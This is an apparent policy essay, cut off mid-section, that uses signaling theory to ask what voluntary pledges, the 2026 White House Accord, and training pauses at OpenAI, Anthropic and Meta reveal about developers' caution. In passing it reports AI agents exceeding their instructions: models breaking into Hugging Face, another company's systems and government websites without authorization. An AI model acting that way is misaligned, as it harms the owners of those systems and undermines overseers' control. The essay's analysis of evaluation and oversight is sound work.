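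AI saves effort for both kinds of applicant but saves more for the weaker one, so the weaker one starts using it for less demanding letters than the stronger one does. Over some range, a weak applicant with AI can improve a letter with less effort than a strong applicant who still writes by hand. A slightly better letter then doesn't show that an applicant is strong, and a strong applicant might need a far better one to stand out. If that takes more effort than the recognition is worth, both kinds submit the same letter and the employer can't tell them apart.

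The work trial corresponds to the capped pause. Vaccari assumes that the trial is easier for strong applicants than for weak ones, by a wider margin than the letter is, and that the employer can offer only a limited amount of trial work. Pooling survives only if every applicant completes the whole trial, because otherwise a strong applicant could do a little more and be believed. A longer trial can end full pooling but still leave partial pooling, much as moving from two weeks to five does in the table.

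A longer trial can even reduce what the employer learns. When trials get longer, the company selling the AI may switch from designing and pricing its product for strong applicants to doing so for weak ones. This seller has no obvious counterpart in AI development, except perhaps consultants who write safety policies for clients. The distinction between letters and trials still seems to apply, though. A careless developer can now produce a long, polished safety framework with little effort, but it would find it harder to fake its conduct in front of an examiner.

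### When competition makes developers alike

Careful and careless developers may also behave alike because competition leaves them little choice. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models rivals that each decide how loosely to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, which improves its owner's chance of winning the market. But if any rival loosens its restrictions past an unknown threshold, a catastrophe destroys them all. The risk therefore depends entirely on the developer with the loosest restrictions.

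A developer that is stricter than its loosest rival can relax a little and raise its chance of winning without changing the risk of catastrophe, because the rival already determines that risk. So it keeps relaxing until it matches the rival. Polborn concludes that in any equilibrium in which developers don't randomize, all of them choose the same restrictions, however much they differ in their willingness to risk disaster. Whether a given level of restriction can last depends only on the most reckless developer, the one that values winning most relative to the harm of a catastrophe.

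Write π for that developer's value of winning, with the loss from a catastrophe set at 1, *N* for the number of developers, and α for how strongly a technical advantage decides the winner. A common level of restrictions can last only if

α(*N* − 1)π / (*N*(*N* + π)) ≤ survival elasticity.

The survival elasticity is the percentage by which the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls when the loosest developer relaxes by 1 percent. If π and α are both 1, the left side is about 0.17 for two developers and 0.12 for six. Two developers will therefore keep loosening to a point where loosening further is more dangerous than six would tolerate. If α is large enough, all the developers drop their restrictions completely, even if none cares much about winning.

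Polborn's model suggests that an audience might see the same safety rules at two companies with very different attitudes to risk, although it is not a signaling model, since its developers hide nothing from one another. The careful company would be wrong to expect any credit for its rules. The model also removes the careful developer's cost advantage. A stricter developer cannot lower the risk while a looser one is active, so restraint costs it the full 10 a week.

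The result is less persuasive where each company's systems can cause separate accidents. A developer that keeps its own models from breaking into other people's computers prevents those break-ins whatever its rivals do, so it has a reason to stay stricter than they are. Competition probably does more to equalize precautions against a shared catastrophe than precautions against a company's own accidents.

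### When the most careful developer does nothing

The most careful developers may not make the most visible gestures, so an audience that assumes they do can misjudge them. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002) show in *Too Cool for School?* that when the audience has other, imperfect information about senders' quality, middling senders may signal while the best do not. They call this countersignaling.

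In the earlier example with three types, a careless developer loses 10 a week, a moderately careful one 7 and a highly careful one 4. The audience pays 30 to a developer it believes is moderately careful and 60 to one it believes is highly careful. Suppose outsiders also know something about each company's record, from former employees and past incidents. The record always looks good for a highly careful developer, looks good one time in ten for a moderately careful one, and always looks bad for a careless one.

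As before, the moderate developer pauses for three weeks and keeps 9. If it relied on its record instead, it would get 60 one time in ten, or 6 on average. The careless developer gains nothing by copying the pause. The highly careful developer doesn't pause and gets the full 60, because its good record shows that it isn't careless and a moderate developer would have paused. If it paused for three weeks too, it would look moderate and keep 18.

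Subjects in experiments by Feltovich and colleagues learned to countersignal, so countersignaling does not require superhuman reasoning. But it works only if the audience has fairly good independent information, and outsiders have little of that about AI developers. Outlook India reports that Google DeepMind, for example, has published a plan for controlling AI agents but did not endorse a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the industry to slow down. Its silence on pacing might come from confidence in its own controls or from a wish to keep going. Without a reliable record, outsiders cannot tell whether a company that makes no gestures is the most careful developer or the least.

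### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

The chemical industry offers a test of whether careless companies join in gestures that require little of them. The main US chemical trade association created the Responsible Care program in October 1989, when the industry's reputation was sinking. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 percent to 14 percent over the decade to 1990. Polls also showed that most people did not distinguish one company from another.

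*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a program with ten principles and more than 100 recommended management practices. Companies had to run a program to reduce waste, for example, but did not have to achieve any particular reduction. Members assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. A board member of the association that ran the program called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist," and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

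King and Lenox suspected that such a program could work as a smoke screen. Left alone, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. A common code hides those differences and lets a company cite the code after an accident as proof that it had followed accepted practice.

To check, they used the federal Toxic Release Inventory, in which plants report their emissions of listed chemicals. They covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and counted a plant as dirty for its kind if it emitted more than predicted. This is fairer than comparing a paint factory with a producer of industrial gases.

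Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, as were companies in dirtier lines of business and those that were large or well known. The first of these tendencies was statistically clear but weak, with a correlation of only 0.08 between membership and relative emissions. So an outsider could infer almost nothing about how clean a company was from its membership, which was, if anything, slight evidence that the company was dirtier than its peers.

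The signaling model can accommodate this if the reward differs between careful and careless developers. King and Lenox argue that dirtier companies gain more from the protection of a common code because campaigners, courts and regulators are more likely to target them. In the numerical example, if being believed careful is worth 90 to a careless developer and 60 to a careful one, only a nine-week pause deters copying, and the careful developer keeps only 24. Joining an association is too small a sacrifice to deter any careless developer from doing the same.

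Members also improved more slowly than non-members after 1990, by about a tenth of the standard deviation in companies' improvement each year. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, partly because that method estimates the effect of membership only from the few companies that joined or left during the period. There is therefore only weak evidence that the program made members worse, but stronger evidence that it did not make their emissions fall faster than other companies'.

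There are reasons to be cautious about the comparison with signaling. Every member of the association had to adopt the code, so most of the 130 member companies in 1990 had joined a trade body rather than volunteered to prove they were responsible. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than other companies, which would make them look dirtier. And emissions measure a company's performance, which depends on old equipment and many other things as well as how much the company cares.

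Later studies did more to separate the program's effect from the kind of company that joins. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, compared 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. To account for self-selection, they used, among other things, companies' membership in the association before the program existed. They estimate that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to similar plants. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase is equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress.

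The same economists found nearly the opposite for accidents. In Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, participation reduced accidents by about 3 a year per 100 plants, or 69 percent. A different statistical method gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants, so the size of the effect is uncertain. One plausible explanation is that an explosion harms the company's own plant and workers, while neighbors bear most of the harm from routine emissions. Companies might follow a voluntary code only where it serves their interests, in which case membership would be weak evidence of how much they would give up for anyone else.

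From 2005 the program required members to obtain third-party certification, which should have made it harder to join in name only. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant average effect on accidents. These findings are a warning for AI, where many proposals rely on adding an auditor to a voluntary code, because checking that a company has the right procedures may not change its results.

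### Promises that AI companies have made together

AI companies have signed similar codes. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 of them, including to test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and report on safety. Apple signed in 2024. The commitments came with no penalties and no system for checking whether companies kept them.

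In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They answered them for all 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83 percent, Anthropic 80, Google 77 and Apple 13. The average was a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

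The companies' scores varied even though all of them had signed, so an outsider could not have predicted a company's score from its signature alone. Knowing the date of signing would have helped, since the seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent and the eight that signed that September averaged 45 percent. But the first group was mostly the leading developers, which have more staff to write reports and more models to report on, so the gap may have little to do with caution.

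The scores measure what companies disclose, which is only loosely related to what they do. A company that guards its models well but says nothing about it gets a zero. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated images and sound, many of them because they make neither. Wang and colleagues also credited companies for steps they might have taken anyway. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps promote the models. Only Google and Inflection published enough to show that they had given their trust and safety teams real resources or authority. The companies behaved most alike where they gave up the least by keeping their promises, as the pooling model would predict.

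Public statements by executives require even less sacrifice. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators with the same access as employees, coordination among companies in democracies, and international agreement on the speed of development. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied, "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to give evaluators similar access. Outlook India points out that neither endorsed the whole plan.

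Musk's reply committed xAI to nothing, and the company had raised $20 billion to expand faster. A careless developer could have written the same three words, particularly if it hoped its rivals would slow down. Altman's promise is somewhat better evidence, because outsiders can later see whether he keeps it, and keeping it would be awkward for a company with something to hide. But Anthropic had already committed to the same step, so even a careless company might have matched it to avoid looking worse.

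On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and to put a committee of its board in charge of the results. These commitments fit on one page, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

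All six signed, so in Bayes's rule the probability of signing is 1 for both careful and careless developers, and the audience should keep its prior. They signed despite disagreeing on the main question. Two weeks earlier, Amodei had written that developers must slow down, while Google's leaders continued to stress acceleration. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces a post in which Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that the Accord "should give people more confidence" that the technology would work as intended. He may be right if the controls are good, but signing the Accord gives nobody a reason to trust Meta more than Google, or either of them more than xAI.

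Careful and careless developers could still come to behave differently under the Accord. It names no common auditor or single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a company can choose a demanding evaluator or an undemanding one. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the government's AI task force has since met the signatories and set a deadline for an external auditor. Meeting the deadline would be another gesture that both types of developer can make, but a careless one might avoid choosing a strict auditor well ahead of time.

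### Shared gestures as norms

Defenders of voluntary pledges can reply that a pledge every company makes may still change how they all behave, and that pledges were never meant to identify the careful companies. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reports that several people called the 2023 commitments a good first step. The commitments were quicker and more flexible than legislation, and they let policymakers see possible rules tried out. Companies later made more specific promises, including written policies on how they would assess risk and at what point they would act on it.

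King and Lenox describe how a code without penalties might work. Leading companies can embarrass laggards at meetings of chief executives. Managers may come to accept new responsibilities, for example toward people who live near a plant. Companies can also share methods that both save money and reduce harm. Sharing these methods would work on a careless company too, since adopting them requires no goodwill.

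Their data partly support this view. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the chemical industry fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it, which would count as a success for the code, though an unusual one. But other things changed in the same years, so the comparison cannot show that the program was responsible for the improvement.

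A norm also changes what later acts reveal. Once every major developer has an outside auditor, dismissing one reveals something about a company, though keeping one does not. In the five-week example, too, failing to pause was more informative than pausing. But people can learn from a lapse only if they can see it, and the smoke screen makes lapses harder to see. A company that quietly stops monitoring its models can still point to its signature.

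The nuclear industry had a stronger arrangement. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite research that credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. Twice the institute passed its findings to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. There were few operators, and regulation limited competition between them, so a careful one risked less by following the common standard.

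In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King likewise finds that effective programs rely on outside pressure, such as the threat of regulation, and on impartial compliance checks. The Accord provides for outside checks but imposes no penalty on a company that fails them. Its text does allow that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." If Congress did so, signing would be even less useful for distinguishing careful developers from careless ones, but careless developers would have more reason to do what they had agreed to.

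## What outsiders can learn from a pause they cannot fully see

A developer may stop training for reasons unrelated to caution, and outsiders often can't tell which reason applied. Suppose a regulator gives a developer a 0.5 probability of being careful, 60 percent of careful developers and 10 percent of careless ones pause in a given year, and neither type has any reason to stop that is unrelated to caution. A pause then raises the regulator's probability that the developer is careful to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 0.86.

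Now suppose that every developer also has a 40 percent chance of pausing for an unrelated reason. A careful developer carries on only if it has neither reason to pause, which happens 24 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.6), so it pauses 76 percent of the time. A careless developer carries on 54 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.6) and pauses 46 percent of the time. After a pause, the regulator's belief that the developer is careful is now 0.76/(0.76 + 0.46), or only 0.62.

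The regulator can recover the lost information by finding out why a developer paused. Out of 100 careful and 100 careless developers, 122 pause. Eighty of them pause for reasons unrelated to caution, and half of those are careful, so the regulator learns nothing from their pauses. Of the other 42, 36 are careful, so the probability that a developer in this group is careful is again 0.86.

When some developers pause for reasons unrelated to caution, a pause is weaker evidence that a developer is careful, but carrying on is equally strong evidence that it is careless. Of the 78 developers that don't pause, 24 are careful, so the regulator's estimate of the probability that any one of them is careful falls to 0.31. It would fall to the same figure if no developer had unrelated reasons to pause, because these reasons remove equal shares of careful and careless developers from the group that carries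 on.

### Reasons other than caution

The pauses of 2026 could have happened for several unrelated reasons. After an incident, such as a model breaking out of a test, any developer has to stop and fix the fault. A model may be unfinished. When computing power is scarce, a developer that stops a training run can use the chips to serve paying customers, so a pause may even bring in money. A company that releases a model with a known fault risks lawsuits. And if it tells the public that a model is too dangerous to release, it advertises the model's power.

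Careless developers may have some of these reasons more often than careful ones. Suppose that incidents force 60 percent of careless developers and 20 percent of careful ones to pause, and that there are no other unrelated reasons to pause. After a pause, the regulator's belief that the developer is careful is about 0.52, barely above its prior. If the regulator also knows that an incident took place, its belief falls to 0.25, because careless developers have three times as many incidents and every developer pauses after one.

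Outsiders may also doubt that a pause happened at all. If 30 percent of the careless developers that keep working falsely announce a pause, then 37 percent of all careless developers announce one, truthfully or not. The regulator's belief is then 0.62, even if no developer has an unrelated reason to stop.

| What else can lead to an announced pause | Careful developers that announce one | Careless developers that announce one | Belief after the announcement |
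|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 percent | 10 percent | 0.86 |
| Unrelated reasons, equally common in both types | 76 percent | 46 percent | 0.62 |
| Incidents, three times as common among careless developers | 68 percent | 64 percent | 0.52 |
| False announcements by careless developers | 60 percent | 37 percent | 0.62 |

The percentages are invented, and nobody has enough cases to estimate the real ones. But they can help outsiders decide what to ask about any particular pause: what the developer gave up, who could see it, and what else would explain the pause.

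### Models held back as too dangerous

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several fluent paragraphs, but published only a small version because it feared people would misuse the full one. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches essay critical of Anthropic, says that Amodei, then at OpenAI, led the research team that built GPT-2.

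Anyone could see which versions were available to download, and the full release later proved that OpenAI had held back a working model. However, OpenAI did not yet sell access to its models, so it lost little revenue by waiting nine months, and the announcement brought it much attention. A careless laboratory would also have had little to lose by doing the same. The staged release was therefore weak evidence of how much OpenAI would give up for safety, even if its fears were sincere.

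Anthropic probably gave up more when it held back Mythos in early 2026. In April it announced that the model could find thousands of unpatched security holes in major operating systems and browsers. The company gave access to only about forty companies, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." If so, the delay hurt Anthropic in the way Qi's model of release timing would predict, by putting its first place at risk.

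The forty companies could confirm that Mythos worked, so it probably wasn't held back because it was unfinished. Everyone else could see from April that they couldn't buy it. But outsiders have only Amodei's later account of the weeks between February and the announcement.

Anthropic also stood to gain from the restriction. One observer told Fortune (2026) that working closely with industry "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world." Richard Whaling, lead researcher at the security startup Charlemagne Labs, shared Anthropic's worry about misuse but thought the company might have other motives too. For instance, if Mythos took a lot of computing power to run, Anthropic might have been unable to offer it to everyone. Careless developers also have more reason to copy a restriction if it impresses large customers.

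An unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos on the day of the announcement. Outsiders can infer that the controls were imperfect, but not much about how cautious Anthropic is, since a cautious developer may also have a contractor with poor security.

### OpenAI's pauses and Meta's delay

OpenAI paused work several times between July and September 2026, mostly after incidents. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters for tasks that could execute code or reach the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It paused reinforcement learning in August. Another pause followed in September, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorization.

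A regulator shouldn't treat each of these pauses as separate evidence. If careful developers made such a pause 76 percent of the time and careless ones 46 percent, two independent pauses would raise the regulator's belief that a developer is careful from 0.5 to 0.62 and then to 0.73. But the July and August pauses both followed the Hugging Face break-in, so together they provide little more evidence than one would. The September pause followed a new disclosure, but a developer that keeps having incidents will keep pausing whether or not it is careful.

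OpenAI said that its stricter security standards had caused significant costs and delays to its research, but few people besides its employees could see those delays. OpenAI gave better evidence of its caution by going beyond the basic repairs. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller runs and gathered more evidence of alignment, meaning that its models behave as their developers intend. A careless developer might have resumed as soon as it had closed the security holes.

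But OpenAI also held back because it had early evidence that Astra, its next model, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability under the company's own safety rules. A careless company might have hesitated too, for fear of legal liability. OpenAI said publicly that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling," according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, but outsiders can't tell how much of the slowdown it could have avoided.

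Customers could judge the limits on Astra more easily. In early September OpenAI announced that only trusted testers would initially get the model's strongest hacking abilities, and warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic meanwhile released updated models that were less likely to refuse legitimate requests. Users could test both companies' claims, but they could not infer that OpenAI was more careful, because Anthropic may have removed restrictions that did little for safety and OpenAI was selling a model with unusually dangerous abilities.

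OpenAI then held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated version. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar," according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions either, so a careless developer might also have delayed the model because it was unfinished.

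OpenAI reportedly shipped another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, while it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. That makes a general shortage of computing power a less likely explanation for the delay, but it also means OpenAI gave up less revenue than if it had released nothing. Publicity is also a possible motive, since the news came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. But The Wall Street Journal reported the delay first, so OpenAI may not have chosen the date.

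Meta's case is weaker evidence. Zuckerberg said in September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. In August Meta had disclosed that a Muse model broke into another company's systems during a misconfigured test, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. If that incident led to the delay, a careless company might also have delayed. Zuckerberg was also suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and saying that Meta had already slowed down by itself helped his argument. Customers could not tell how long the delay was unless they knew when Meta had planned to launch the model.

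### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also stopped the general release of new advanced models.

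Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial in a race" in which leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, six weeks would be nearly half of that lead. Amodei put the usual lead over major Chinese developers at no more than six to 12 months, and six weeks is 12 to 23 percent of that.

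Anthropic's finances support his claim that delay is expensive. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of the company's revenue in a recent quarter. Anthropic could therefore lose a lot of revenue if its next model is late.

Amodei also said that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. If outsiders could confirm this, they could rule out the most common explanation for other companies' pauses, and the delay would be better evidence of caution than OpenAI's in August. But Anthropic had its own incidents earlier in the year, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the delay was a precaution or a late response to those incidents.

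*Same Song, New Ticker* makes the main objection, which is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. A careless developer that had always planned to start its next run in January could announce that it had delayed the run from November.

Outsiders also couldn't see some of Anthropic's other work. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that three unreleased models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on November 9. This work affects how much the company gave up by delaying pretraining, though it doesn't prove that the claim of a delay is false. If researchers spend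 the six weeks improving methods for the next model, and those improvements later save four weeks, the delay sets Anthropic back by only two weeks.

A hold on general release leaves even more room for other work. Anthropic had already said in an August risk report that it had no plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It could still use the model internally. The hold deprives Anthropic of sales and protects the public from misuse of the withheld models, but it doesn't necessarily slow work on their successors. A company might benefit a little from withholding a strong model, because rivals can't study it without access.

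Anthropic did announce one limit on internal use. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to make future models more capable. Safety and security work are exempt. Two weeks is shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Tech Trenches notes that he didn't say whether anyone would check, and a developer could relabel some of its ordinary research as safety work.

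The staff transfers may be better evidence than the delay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Many of the first group came from the teams that train and run its models. A careless developer could recover from a single six-week delay, but losing these people would set it back further every month. Job applicants can probably also check the transfers more easily than a training schedule.

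Some of the security work would appeal to a careless developer too. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters that make its models and methods harder to steal. Thieves could remove a stolen model's safeguards, so protecting it lowers risk. But a company that cares only about profit would also want to keep its most valuable property from competitors.

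Publicity is another possible motive. Anthropic's shares had begun trading 11 days earlier and rose on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic's warnings tend to come close to product launches and fundraising, but says it can't prove anyone planned this. AI companies launch products and raise money so often that almost any announcement would come close to a launch or a fundraising round.

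### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had disclosed a delay before the November essay. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before selling shares to the public, is dated October 26. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic wrote in the risk section that it had delayed pretraining a new model to protect against theft of the model's weights and its intellectual property. Tech Trenches quotes the length as "more than a month" and treats it as the same delay that Amodei announced later.

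If both documents describe the same delay, Anthropic disclosed it before November, when pretraining was originally due to start, so it did not miss the deadline and then call the delay caution. The filing does not rule out that Anthropic already expected to miss the deadline for other reasons.

Legal liability makes the disclosure more credible. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement about something important to investors. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake, and a deliberate falsehood can be a crime. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable, but they have a defense if they show that they investigated with reasonable care, which gives them a strong reason to check the facts beforehand.

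In the earlier example, false announcements by careless developers reduced the regulator's belief from 0.86 to 0.62. If the threat of lawsuits and prosecution deterred all such announcements, the belief would return to 0.86. Liability deters lies about a delay, but it does not help the regulator tell a careful developer from a careless one when both really delayed.

The threat of a shareholder lawsuit is also weaker here than in most cases of false disclosure. Shareholders usually sue because a company hid bad news and the share price fell when the news came out. A company that invented a delay would be making up bad news, so people who bought its shares could have trouble showing that the lie lost them money. The risk of prosecution and the checks by lawyers and banks still make it unlikely that a company would invent a delay outright. But the law would do little to stop Anthropic from giving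 a flattering account of why it delayed.

Federal law also forbids fraud in statements that a listed company makes outside its filings, so Amodei's essay carried some legal risk. Investors who sued over it would generally have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, which is harder than proving that a registration statement was wrong.

A company also has less reason to exaggerate a safety delay when it is trying to sell shares than when it is trying to impress regulators, because investors might dislike the delay. Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz of the newsletter thezvi even argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company played down its willingness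 to make real sacrifices for safety. However, lawyers tend to put every conceivable risk into a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence of how much revenue Anthropic would give up.

Anthropic's two explanations of the delay also differ. It told investors about the risk of theft, which threatens profits as well as safety. A month later, in November, Amodei also mentioned alignment. Anthropic may have expanded its plans in between, or it may have emphasized what each audience cared about. If protection against theft was the main reason, a careless developer with equally valuable weights might have accepted a similar delay.

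### Evaluators inside the company

The most direct way to check a pause is to let somebody independent watch it. In September, Amodei called for embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. They would verify that a company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training processes. He compared them to the bank supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, and called embedding them the key step for making commitments about pace verifiable.

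To verify the six-week delay, an evaluator would need the schedule from before the decision and records of what the computing clusters ran in the meantime. The evaluator would also need managers' messages about the reasons for it, which would help show whether the company delayed the run out of caution or because the data weren't ready.

In the example with 122 pauses, suppose an evaluator investigates each one and reports whether it found an unrelated reason. If it misses a fifth of the unrelated reasons, 58 developers get clean reports and 44 of them are careful, so a clean report raises outsiders' belief that a developer is careful to 0.76. If it misses half, 82 developers get clean reports and 56 of them are careful, so belief reaches only 0.68, not much higher than the 0.62 outsiders would have reached without an evaluator. The quality of the evaluator's access therefore matters a lot.

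*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. But Mowshowitz writes on thezvi that companies are not providing the full employee-like access they promised, because even a company with nothing else to hide has intellectual property to protect. This problem is likely to last, because the records that would best explain why a company delayed a training run also contain the details of how it trains its models.

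METR's review of Anthropic is an example of what partial access can achieve. The nonprofit worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, studied internal data on performance, training compute and staffing, as well as surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the review was separate from the embedded evaluators' work and began before it (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

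METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping its researchers. The estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). So while Amodei was publicly calling for a slower pace, outsiders learned that his company had been speeding up. He may have been sincere, since he cited this acceleration as a reason to slow down. But anyone who judged Anthropic only by its essays and withheld models could easily have misjudged its pace.

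Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but have to rely on METR's judgment of it. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even readers who fully trust METR should remain unsure.

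McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that details of what drove the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. A careful developer would have reason to worry about that, but a careless one would give the same explanation, so the redactions are hardly evidence either way. Inviting METR in was better evidence, because Anthropic risked embarrassment shortly before it sold shares to the public, and METR did publish an embarrassing conclusion.

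The review cannot confirm the six-week delay. It ended in October, before pretraining was due to begin, and it measured the speed of progress, not the company's schedule. A repeat a year later might not detect the delay either. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would lose only about 12 percent of a year's improvement, which would reduce a twofold pace to roughly 1.8-fold. METR's range is far too wide to reveal such a change. An evaluator could verify the delay much more easily by checking when the training jobs started.

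### Plans published in advance

A developer can also make a pause easier to check by publishing its plans beforehand. If Anthropic had said in the summer that pretraining would start in November, outsiders would not have to take the original date on trust. If it had also published its conditions for going ahead, they could see whether it applied them or changed them later.

Anthropic already publishes some dated safety goals. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap includes the goal of having "world-class internal red-teaming" by January 1, 2027, meaning a staff team that attacks the company's safeguards to find weaknesses. The pretraining delay may end that same month. If Anthropic began pretraining without meeting the goal, outsiders could reasonably ask why it was satisfied with its progress. But "world-class" is vague, and the company will presumably judge for itself whether it has succeeded.

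These goals also bind the company only loosely. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic describes its roadmap items as public goals, not commitments, and can change them. Outsiders can still learn from the goals if they keep the earlier versions. A company that regularly meets its dates, or explains in detail why it missed them, gives outsiders a record to compare with its next announcement.

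But published dates also give careless developers a way to fake a pause. A company that expects to be ready in January could announce a November start, then "delay" it by two months and claim credit for caution. Evaluators could check for this by comparing the announced date with internal schedules and reservations of computing power. To keep these from its rivals, the developer could give an evaluator its full schedule in confidence well before the run, and the evaluator could later report whether the company had moved the date and why.

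## Which costs predict conduct when more is at stake

A pause shows at most how much a developer was willing to give up at the time. But an audience mostly wants to predict how the developer will behave later, when its models may be much more powerful and the rewards for carelessness may be much larger. Sacrifices of the same size can differ a lot as evidence of later behavior, depending on when the developer bears the loss and whether its later conduct changes how much it loses.

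### Four kinds of cost

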